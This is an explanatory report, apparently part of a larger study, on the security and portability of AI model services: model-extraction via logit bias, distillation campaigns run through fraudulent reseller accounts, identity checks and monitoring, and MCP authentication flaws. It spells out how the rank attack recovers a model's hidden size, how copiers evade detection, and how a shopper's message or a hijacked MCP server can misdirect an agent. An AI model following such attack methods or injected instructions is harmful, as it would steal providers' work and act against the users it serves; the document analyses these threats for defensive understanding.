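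The risk to a customer depends more on what other customers can do on a shared machine than on the provider's size. A hospital that runs its own model on rented hardware should pay for a GPU that no other customer uses, or at least one with separate memory for each customer. The furniture shop only sends text, so it would gain little from its own GPU. It should choose a host that doesn't run strangers' code on the same machines, and if it uses OpenRouter, it should supply its own key.

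## Can providers keep out copiers and stolen accounts?

A customer who only sends text has few ways to reach another customer's data, but can still learn something about the model from each answer. A competitor that collects enough answers can train its own model on them. Providers try to keep such customers out, but some use false names, resellers or somebody else's access key, so providers have to look more closely at every customer, including legitimate ones.

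### How a model's scores revealed its size

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker with ordinary access can extract part of a model. They worked out the secret size of a layer in several OpenAI models by sending requests and doing arithmetic on the replies.

Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of this list, the *hidden size*, is a clue to how large the whole model is. The last layer turns the list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden states of Meta's early Llama models had only 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Because so many scores are computed from so few numbers, they can't all vary independently.

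Suppose a tiny model has a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its last layer gives "working" the score *a*, "days" the score *b*, "business" the score *a* + *b*, and "weeks" the score 2*a* − *b*.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | "working" | "days" | "business" | "weeks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
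| Third | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can notice that the third row is always twice the first row minus the second. A fourth prompt would also give some combination of the first two rows. The number of rows that nobody can build from the others is the *rank* of the table. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden size. In general, the table of scores Q is the product of the hidden states H and the last layer W, so its rank can't exceed the hidden size *h*:

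Q = H × W, so rank(Q) ≤ h

With enough varied prompts, the rank almost always reaches *h*. The researchers checked this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden size of 2,048. The rank rose with each new prompt and levelled off at about 2,048. Rounding errors keep later rows from being exact combinations of earlier ones, so the attacker looks for the point where new rows suddenly add almost nothing.

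No commercial service the researchers knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called *logit bias*. Together, these let an attacker work out the missing scores. If the attacker gives "weeks" a bonus of 20 and it comes out 14 above the usual top token, its real score is 6 below that token's. Each request revealed the scores of four tokens. Measuring a hidden size of 2,048 takes slightly more than 2,048 prompts and the scores of as many tokens for each prompt. That comes to roughly a million requests (2,048 × 2,048 ÷ 4).

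These requests were very short, so the attack was cheap. Finding the hidden size of OpenAI's babbage model cost about $2, and finding it for two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 to $800. OpenAI confirmed the results. The researchers also recovered the whole last layer of babbage and a smaller model, ada, for less than $20 in total, apart from a mathematical transformation that they couldn't determine. They estimated that extracting GPT-3.5's last layer would cost at least $2,000, but they did not extract it.

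One layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't describe the exact changes but say they resemble the defences suggested in the paper. These include removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Providers can also add noise to the scores, though too much makes the model less useful. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores so that their rank no longer reveals the hidden size.

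Most of these restrictions also limit what honest customers can do. Some customers use logit bias to keep a model's output in a fixed format. Customers also need log-probabilities to run the strongest software test for model substitution, so a provider that hides them to protect its model makes substitution harder to detect. OpenAI still returned some log-probabilities a year after the attack, which suggests that a provider can block the attack without hiding them completely.

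### Copying the answers instead of the file

*Distillation* means training one model on another model's answers. A company could ask Claude to solve 100,000 programming tasks, then train its own model to produce the same solutions. AI companies often distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, which is an uncontroversial practice.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a file that works immediately and gives the same kinds of answers as the original on every subject, but has to break into the provider's systems or find help inside the company. A distiller doesn't get the weights, so it needs its own model and the chips to train it on. The resulting model imitates the original mainly on the subjects the distiller asked about.

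Better server security doesn't prevent distillation, because copiers train on the answers the provider sells. Hiding log-probabilities doesn't prevent it either, since plain text is enough. The provider can forbid distillation in its terms of use, but then has to work out which customers are breaking them.

### Three campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

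| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly tried to copy | Why Anthropic blames it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and censorship-safe replies to political questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
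| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, its infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The prompts were also unusual. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which would give another model examples of reasoning to learn from. They also had Claude grade answers, which a developer can use to train a model by trial and error. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

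This evidence is specific, and Anthropic says in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But the announcement only describes the evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for US limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Its 150,000 exchanges might be enough to teach a model a narrow skill, but they can't account for all of a model's abilities. Anthropic also says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, because a developer chooses which answers to train on and has little use for refusals, but the announcement includes no tests of the finished models.

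### Bigger numbers and weaker proof

In the same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

The largest case concerns the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Lawfare reports that Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the US broadcaster WDEZ, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500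 accounts. The periods for the two exchange counts overlap, so the counts can't be added together.

These campaigns are hard to spot because each account's average use can look normal. In the first count, each account made about 1,150 exchanges in 45 days, or 26 a day, as a keen office worker might. At the peak of the second, each account averaged about 860 a day. That is a lot for a person typing, but a coding agent could reach that number in normal use because it makes a new request at every step.

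On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further than the companies had. Their joint advisory on distillation named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of those firms' development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and it dates R1's release to early 2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3, which may explain other parts of the list. The list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that can be used without a fraudulent account. These problems are a reason not to treat the advisory's details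 as settled, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which supports sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any company's development, and that the debate rested on disclosures by the companies affected. The agencies' advisory now asserts that distillation is central, citing mainly the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures still don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

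Some critics reject the complaint itself. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they called Anthropic hypocritical because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work without permission. Others suspected that Anthropic wanted tighter rules for its Chinese competitors. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly attributes the US government's campaign to unease over China's progress, especially with open models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the US tries to hold back Chinese AI models.

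The hypocrisy charge may be fair, but it doesn't refute the complaint about false accounts. A company can believe that anyone should be free to train on public text and still object to customers who lie about who they are.

### The trade in accounts

Most people who buy access through unauthorised resellers aren't building a rival to Claude. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market that serves students, professors, hobbyists and software companies. Its resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", often charge about a tenth of Anthropic's price. Different businesses supply the accounts, handle payments, run the routers and find customers, so when a provider shuts one down, the others can replace it and carry on.

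Resellers can undercut the official price because many of their accounts cost them little. Some collect free trial credit, resell other people's unused allowances or misuse discounts for schools and companies. Others divide one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, which is profitable because heavy use costs much less by subscription than by the token. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards, but Qian couldn't establish what share.

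Resellers may also make money from their customers' conversations. A programmer's session with a coding agent contains real problems, the model's attempts and the version that finally worked, all useful for training another model. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling these records, but Qian found no proof that resellers do so systematically. If they do, a company could distil Claude by buying them, without opening an account. Martindale calls this route harder to stop than direct attacks.

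Criminals use resellers too. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The NCSC explained that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

A reseller helps an attacker hide, because the provider sees the reseller's account and internet address instead of the attacker's. If the provider bans the account, the reseller can move the attacker to another. But the NCSC's explanation suggests that closing every reseller would not end the attacks, since attackers could switch to open-weight models on their own machines. The agency said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new and that ordinary security practice would prevent nearly all of what it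 had seen.

### Identity checks and regional limits

Anthropic has tightened its rules. To register, a customer needs a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. In September 2025, Anthropic also excluded companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. Since April 2026, it has asked some users for a government ID and a live photo of their face.

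According to Qian, each new check has led to a business that gets around it. Some sellers use AI to make fake documents or faces. Others recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person and then sell the accounts. The recruits bear much of the risk, since criminals can reuse their faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts.

Resellers charge far less for access than Anthropic does, which is further evidence that the checks have had limited success. If the checks had made accounts scarce, resellers would have to charge more than Anthropic. The price is only a rough guide, though, because stolen cards and the possible sale of conversations also keep it down. Qian relies partly on informal conversations and public posts.

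The checks also inconvenience honest users and reduce their privacy. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* says that users in China frequently report suspensions without warning. A student who loses an account may turn to a reseller, who can read every message, so a rule meant to improve security can leave that student less secure. Anthropic has also strengthened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. Independent researchers with little money depend on the same routes.

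Identity checks would probably make little difference to the furniture shop. It is a registered business with a bank account and an address, so it can prove its identity once and carry on. Such checks are easiest for established companies in supported countries.

### Watching for copiers

A provider can also look for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect signs of distillation, such as very large numbers of similar prompts about one valuable skill. A prompt asking for a careful data analysis looks harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

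Even an accurate monitor would flag many honest customers, because copiers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. A monitor that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. The provider can reduce these errors by combining signals, for example by acting only when flagged accounts also share a payment card, but copiers can respond by using more cards.

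Researchers are especially likely to trigger false alarms. The tests for model substitution send hundreds of prompts in a fixed format, and one test begins by asking the official model for large numbers of obscure facts. A safety researcher who tries 10,000 variations of a harmful request would look even more suspicious.

A false alarm matters more if the provider secretly changes its answers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that copiers gain less from them. This could work well against a real copier, who would unknowingly train on flawed material. But a wrongly suspected customer would pay for the advertised model and receive something worse, which is hard to distinguish from model substitution. Anthropic says it is developing similar measures that would not make the service worse for legitimate customers.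 Blocking a suspicious account openly would be safer, because an honest customer could then appeal.

Monitoring also requires the provider to keep data. Anthropic said in June that storing conversations with Claude Fable 5 for 30 days helps it study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital might reject the service solely because it stores conversations.

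A copier can also divide its requests among several providers, so that none sees the whole pattern. Anthropic shares technical signs of such campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers. According to an article in Just Security, such sharing was still limited in April because companies were unsure what competition law lets them tell competitors. The article proposes guidance like the US government's 2014 statement that competition law should not obstruct the sharing of cybersecurity information. Such guidance would be most useful if it covered technical signs of fraud and left out customers' conversations.

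It is hard to judge how well these measures work, but monitoring seems to make distillation slower and more expensive without preventing it. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but only after millions of exchanges. Even after strengthening its defences, Anthropic attributed about nine times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to all three companies in the February announcement combined. Better detection may account for some of the increase.

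### Protecting the customer's key

Identity checks don't stop a thief who uses a real customer's key. If the key belongs to a furniture shop that has already proved its identity, the provider sees an approved customer sending more requests than usual. The shop pays the bill and may also have its account suspended for the thief's behaviour.

Keys leak easily, and strangers use the ones they find, as they did with the OpenAI key that researchers leaked on purpose. The NCSC warned in November that attackers with AI tools can take just minutes to find "a forgotten key or an unprotected API" that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

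The usual precautions are simple. The shop should keep its key on its own server and never in its website's code, where any visitor could copy it. It should use a separate key for each application, delete keys it no longer needs and replace the others regularly. If the provider allows it, the shop can restrict the key to its server's internet address. A larger company can keep the provider's key in its own router, as PayPal does.

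A spending limit reduces the damage but can interrupt the service. If the assistant normally costs 20 euros a day and the shop sets a daily limit of 60, a thief can add at most 40 euros to a normal day's bill. But the assistant stops when spending reaches the limit, whether the cause is a thief or an unusually busy sale. An alert at 40 euros would give someone at the shop a chance to find the cause before that happens.

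These measures burden honest customers less than identity checks or monitoring do, and they require no extra personal data. But they protect only the customers who use them, and they have no effect on resellers who open their own accounts.

### Two models withdrawn worldwide

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

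Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide because it couldn't tell American users from foreign ones at short notice. A phone number or billing address shows roughly where a customer is, but not their citizenship, and a company account may serve employees of many nationalities. More identity checks would have allowed a narrower response, but Anthropic would first have had to collect proof of citizenship from a vast number of people. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says companies now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality.

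The government did not publish the order. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which someone had used to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also argued that no company can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't tell which side was right without the government's evidence.

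The government eased the restrictions on 26 June by letting certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic planned to restore access the next day. Most customers therefore lost the models for almost three weeks without any technical fault, far longer than in the Microsoft outage in November.

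The order's legal basis is disputed. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department relied on two powers. One lets it place temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

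The difficulty is that a customer of a model service receives only text, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada had also sued to overturn the order.

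Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that the department regularly sends companies private letters restricting sales to particular buyers, but that this order was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world. The order's withdrawal left open whether the government could do the same again.

### What the law requires

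Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The law's introductory text lists threats that providers should consider, including theft of the model, unauthorised access and attempts to get around safety measures.

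This duty clearly covers break-ins to copy the weights. Whether it covers distillation is much less clear, since the copier receives only answers that the provider agreed to sell. The article also doesn't require providers to check customers' identity documents. A provider could decide that adequate security includes such checks, but it would also have to comply with EU data protection law when collecting the documents.

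The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for cloud companies' foreign customers in January 2024 but had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. The proposal covered services that let customers run software they choose, so it would apply more naturally to a company that rents out GPUs than to a model service that only answers prompts. The September 2026 advisory on distillation makes recommendations but creates no legal duty.

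The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a U.S. House committee advanced in April 2026, would require the government to identify companies that carry out copying campaigns and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would also create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them. Just Security supports this approach but accepts that cloud providers and routers would have to screen their customers for links to the listed companies. Sanctions could also cause trouble for American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, even if they have never used a reseller.

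## How hard is it to move an application to another model service?

The furniture shop may have to switch models even if it is happy with its current one. A government order can remove a model overnight, as happened in June 2026, and providers routinely retire old models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days (Kim, 2026, *When the Model Retires*). After the shutdown date, requests to the old model fail.

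Replacing the model is only part of the work, because the shop's assistant also has instructions, tools and an index for searching product manuals. It may even use a *fine-tuned* model, which is an existing model trained further, in this case on the shop's past conversations.

### What the shop can take with it

| Part | What copies across | What the shop has to rebuild | What usually stays behind |
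|---|---|---|---|
| Request format | Everything, if the new provider accepts the same format | Otherwise, the code that builds requests and reads answers | Features that only the old provider offers |
| Prompts | The text | Wording that the new model misreads | Instructions the old provider added |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and the shop's own refund code | The format around them | Tools that the provider runs, such as web search |
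| Stored conversations | Copies in the shop's database | Code that relied on the provider's storage | The provider's cache |
| Search index | The original documents | The index, if the model that made it changes | The old provider's indexing model |
| Fine-tuned model | The training examples | A new fine-tuned model | The parameters, unless the model is open-weight |
| Safety filters | The shop's own filters | Settings, and the handling of refusals | The provider's classifiers |
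| Access rules | The list of who may do what | Accounts, keys and spending limits | The old keys |
| Logs | Whatever the shop recorded or can export | Reports and alerts | The provider's internal monitoring records |

The last column describes common practice. There seems to be no systematic comparison of what providers let customers export, so the shop should check its contract and export its data before closing the account.

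Stored conversations are easy to move if the shop keeps its own copies, because its application already sends the whole conversation at every turn. They are harder to move if the provider keeps them. OpenAI's Assistants API, which stored conversations for customers, shut down in August 2026, and Kim notes that leaving it meant rewriting code, not just changing a model's name.

An application that moves in the middle of a long conversation also loses the old provider's discount for cached text. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, sent the same history to a DeepSeek model that had cached it and a Qwen model that had not. At 100,000 tokens, the request to Qwen cost about 25 times as much. The lost discount explains the increase, since sending the text to DeepSeek without a cache would have cost even more. Qwen also split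 the same text into about 1.4 times as many tokens, so a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. The shop could avoid most of this cost by letting open chats finish at the old provider. A coding agent with hours of history would lose a larger discount by moving partway through.

### Why the same request gets different behaviour

Many hosts and routers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so an application may need only a new web address, key and model name to connect to one of them. The new model may still follow the application's instructions differently, because the shared format only specifies where the instructions go in the request and where the answer appears in the response.

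Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in their requests. For 12% to 24% of questions, depending on the upgrade and the test, the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation.

Average scores hid many of these changes. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on a set of hard mathematics problems but did reliably worse on 6% of them. In an instruction-following test of 300 prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on 20 and worse on 40. Almost all of the drop in the average disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in formatting. A shopper wouldn't notice such differences, but they could stop the shop's software from reading the answer.

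The researchers chose tests that the models neither always passed nor always failed, so answers to an easy question about refunds would probably change less often. But all three models came from one company, and moving between companies could change more.

A new model may also reject a setting that the old one accepted, such as a limit on the length of answers. Failures like this are not always visible. Kim found a tool for identifying dog breeds whose code hid the error caused by calling a retired model, and the tool answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

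For an assistant that can issue refunds, changes in how it acts matter more than changes in wording. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that swapping the model behind an agent changed its compliance rate in a pressure test by up to 3.3 percentage points, from 97.1% with Gemma to 93.8% with GLM. That difference more than doubles the failure rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

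### Do old prompts work on a new model?

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* lists several reasons a prompt written for one model can fail on another, including different length limits and less reliable structured output. Studies differ on how much this matters, partly because they use different comparisons.

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-70B with the best prompt found for GPT-5. Llama solved 68.7% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 79.5% when it used the best prompt found for Llama itself. This is a demanding comparison, because few businesses search for the best possible prompt for any model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) instead compared transferred prompts with each model's ordinary prompt, and found that accuracy fell by an average of only 1.4% across 11 models.

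*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search company Tursio tested its product on GPT-4.1 with prompts written for GPT-4-32k. The prompts passed 98% of the tests, and 100% after a rewrite. The initial 2% of failures mattered because failed tests blocked the company's usual software release process.

The closest case to the furniture shop is the software company Verint's question-answering service, which handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly to help customer-support staff. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the service's move away from Claude 3 Haiku. Two candidate models failed because they couldn't consistently produce output in the format Verint's software required. A third, Qwen3-32B, had the same problem until the team added examples to the prompt. The old prompt otherwise worked well, and neither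 manual nor automatic rewriting produced a clearly better one.

Verint's service probably improved. Qwen correctly answered an estimated 10 or so percentage points more of the company's own test questions than the old model did, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16 points. Qwen was also faster and cheaper. But it couldn't process files, so Verint needed a second model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, to handle them. The tests were small and only in English.

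### Rebuilding the search index

The assistant can't process every product manual for each question, so it first searches for relevant passages. An *embedding model* converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores these lists. When a shopper asks a question, the same model converts it into an embedding, and the software searches the index for the closest matches.

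Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the software scores similarity by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The old model turns a question about a broken table leg into (0.9, 0.1). The index contains a repair guide at (0.8, 0.2) and a page on delivery times at (0.1, 0.9). The guide scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the delivery page scores 0.18, so the search finds the guide.

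A new embedding model might turn the same question into (0.2, 0.9). The guide would then score 0.34 and the delivery page 0.83, so the shopper would get an answer about delivery times. This can happen even if the new model works properly, because each model develops its own arrangement of numbers during training. The first number in one model's list has no particular relation to the first number in another's, and the lists may have different lengths.

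The shop therefore has to convert all its documents again with the new model. OpenAI charges $0.02 per million tokens for *text-embedding-3-small* and $0.13 for *text-embedding-3-large*.

| Collection | Tokens | Cost with the small model | Cost with the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pages of 500 tokens | 5 million | $0.10 | $0.65 |
| 1 million documents of 1,000 tokens | 1 billion | $20 | $130 |
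| 100 million documents of 1,000 tokens | 100 billion | $2,000 | $13,000 |

The conversion costs the furniture shop less than a cup of coffee. These figures exclude storage, staff time and testing, which will usually cost more. They also apply only if the shop still has the original documents.

A large company can keep its old index in use while it builds a new one. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes a small program that translates new embeddings into the old model's arrangement. To train it, the company converts a sample of documents with both models and adjusts the program to minimise the average squared difference:

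L = (1/N) × Σ ‖g(bⱼ) − aⱼ‖²

Here aⱼ is the old embedding of document j, bⱼ is the new one, g is the translation and N is the number of documents in the sample. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) reports that, with this method, the top ten results contain 95% to 99% as many of the right documents as they would with a rebuilt index. But it concludes that reusing an old index only postpones the conversion for a company that wants to move completely.

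The shop can also change the model that writes its answers without rebuilding the index, as long as it can still use the old embedding model. An open-weight embedding model is the safest choice because the shop can keep running it after leaving the provider.

### How much work do real moves take?

Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. For 3,931 of these changes, Kim could see which files and lines the developers had edited.

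| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 5 | 63 |
| Document search | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

The order makes sense, but the exact figures are uncertain. Only 62 of the changes involved fine-tuned models. Two people checked a sample of 300 changes by hand and judged that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model. Among those, the median for each of the three more complex types was between 224 and 411 lines.

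The study also provides little evidence about moves between providers, because only about 8% of the developers who named a new model had switched provider. Most moved to a newer model from the same company.

Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, though not all of those applications had stopped working. Longer notice seems to help: 89% of moves were late after Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, compared with 13% after OpenAI's one-year notice for the Assistants API. But other factors matter too, since 97% of the matched changes for one OpenAI model were late despite six months' notice.

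Software that lets an application use several providers did not make developers act sooner. Kim says that it reduces the size of the change, but the median number of added lines was 20 with such software and 8 without it. Larger applications may be more likely to use it, which would explain the difference.

Good evidence on the total time and money needed to switch is missing. Kim counts lines of code, but one changed line can require a week of testing. Casey and colleagues measure quality and speed but don't report how many hours or how much money Verint spent. To judge how strongly model services lock customers in, a regulator would need those figures for ordinary businesses moving between providers.

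### Three common interfaces

Shared interfaces can reduce this work, but each covers only part of an application.

| Interface | Who governs it | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request format | OpenAI, though other companies copy it | How an application sends messages to a model and receives answers | The model's behaviour, and features that copies leave out |
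| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Agentic AI Foundation | How an application finds and uses tools and data | Which tool the model chooses, and how well it uses it |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Agentic AI Foundation | How agents find each other and hand over tasks | How each agent does its work |

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). MCP was among the new foundation's first projects, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block were founding contributors.

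With MCP, the shop puts a small program called an *MCP server* in front of its order system. The server lists what it can do, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and any application that supports MCP can use it. Like the common format inside PayPal's router, this saves the shop from building a separate connection for every pair of systems. The shop can keep its servers when it changes its model.

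MCP is also a counterexample to AWS's complaint that standards take too long, since it moved from one company's project to a foundation in 13 months. But fast changes make extra work for developers. The July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed sessions so that any copy of a server can handle any request, and developers have to change software that relied on them. The project has since promised that features it plans to remove will keep working for at least 12 months.

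Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version came out in March 2026, and the protocol joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. The shop's assistant could read a delivery company's card and ask the company's agent to collect the broken table. Microsoft (2026) says that developers can replace one of their own agents with a remote A2A agent without changing the code that calls it, though, as with request formats, the new agent may not do the job as well.

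### How MCP handles identity and permissions

An open interface to the shop's order system is useful to attackers too, so the server has to know who is calling and what they may do. For this, MCP uses OAuth, an existing standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. If a delivery company runs an MCP server, the process works roughly like this:

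1. The shop's assistant contacts the server and learns which *authorisation server* handles its sign-ins.
2. An employee of the shop signs in there and approves certain permissions, such as changing delivery dates.
3. The authorisation server gives the assistant a token, a temporary pass with those permissions.
4. The assistant includes the token in its requests, and the MCP server checks it.

The token shows that somebody granted permission, but not that the assistant is using that permission sensibly. If a shopper's message tricks the model into changing someone else's delivery, the token is still valid, so the shop should grant as few permissions as possible.

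*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which offered their tools without any sign-in. Every one of the 119 OAuth servers that the researchers could test had at least one flaw. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a separate audit of 414 servers in July, reported 68 vulnerabilities and found that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth.

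These figures don't mean that most companies' MCP servers are open to theft, because a server that only provides public information may not need a sign-in, and one without OAuth may use another method, such as an access key. Padilla also found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, which suggests that many were experiments. The result for the 119 OAuth servers is more worrying, because their operators had tried to control access.

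A server can also change after the shop has approved it. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August. Among servers with more than one version, 40.6% had unannounced changes in what they advertised, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. MCP doesn't alert applications already using a server when it moves. Many of these changes are probably ordinary updates, but an attacker who took over a trusted server could also exploit the lack of alerts.

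This kind of attack has already happened. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an unofficial MCP server for sending email through the Postmark service had worked normally for 15 versions until an update made it secretly copy every message to an outside address. There are far fewer counts of such attacks than of flaws, so it is hard to say how often attackers succeed.

The July 2026 release addresses some of the OAuth problems. Zhou and Zhang found that 96.6% of the OAuth servers they tested had flaws in *dynamic client registration*, which lets an unknown application register itself automatically. MCP is now replacing this method with one where the application publishes a description of itself at a web address. If a reply includes the name of the authorisation server that sent it, applications must also check that name. Without this check, a malicious service could get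 an application to send it a sign-in code issued by a legitimate service.

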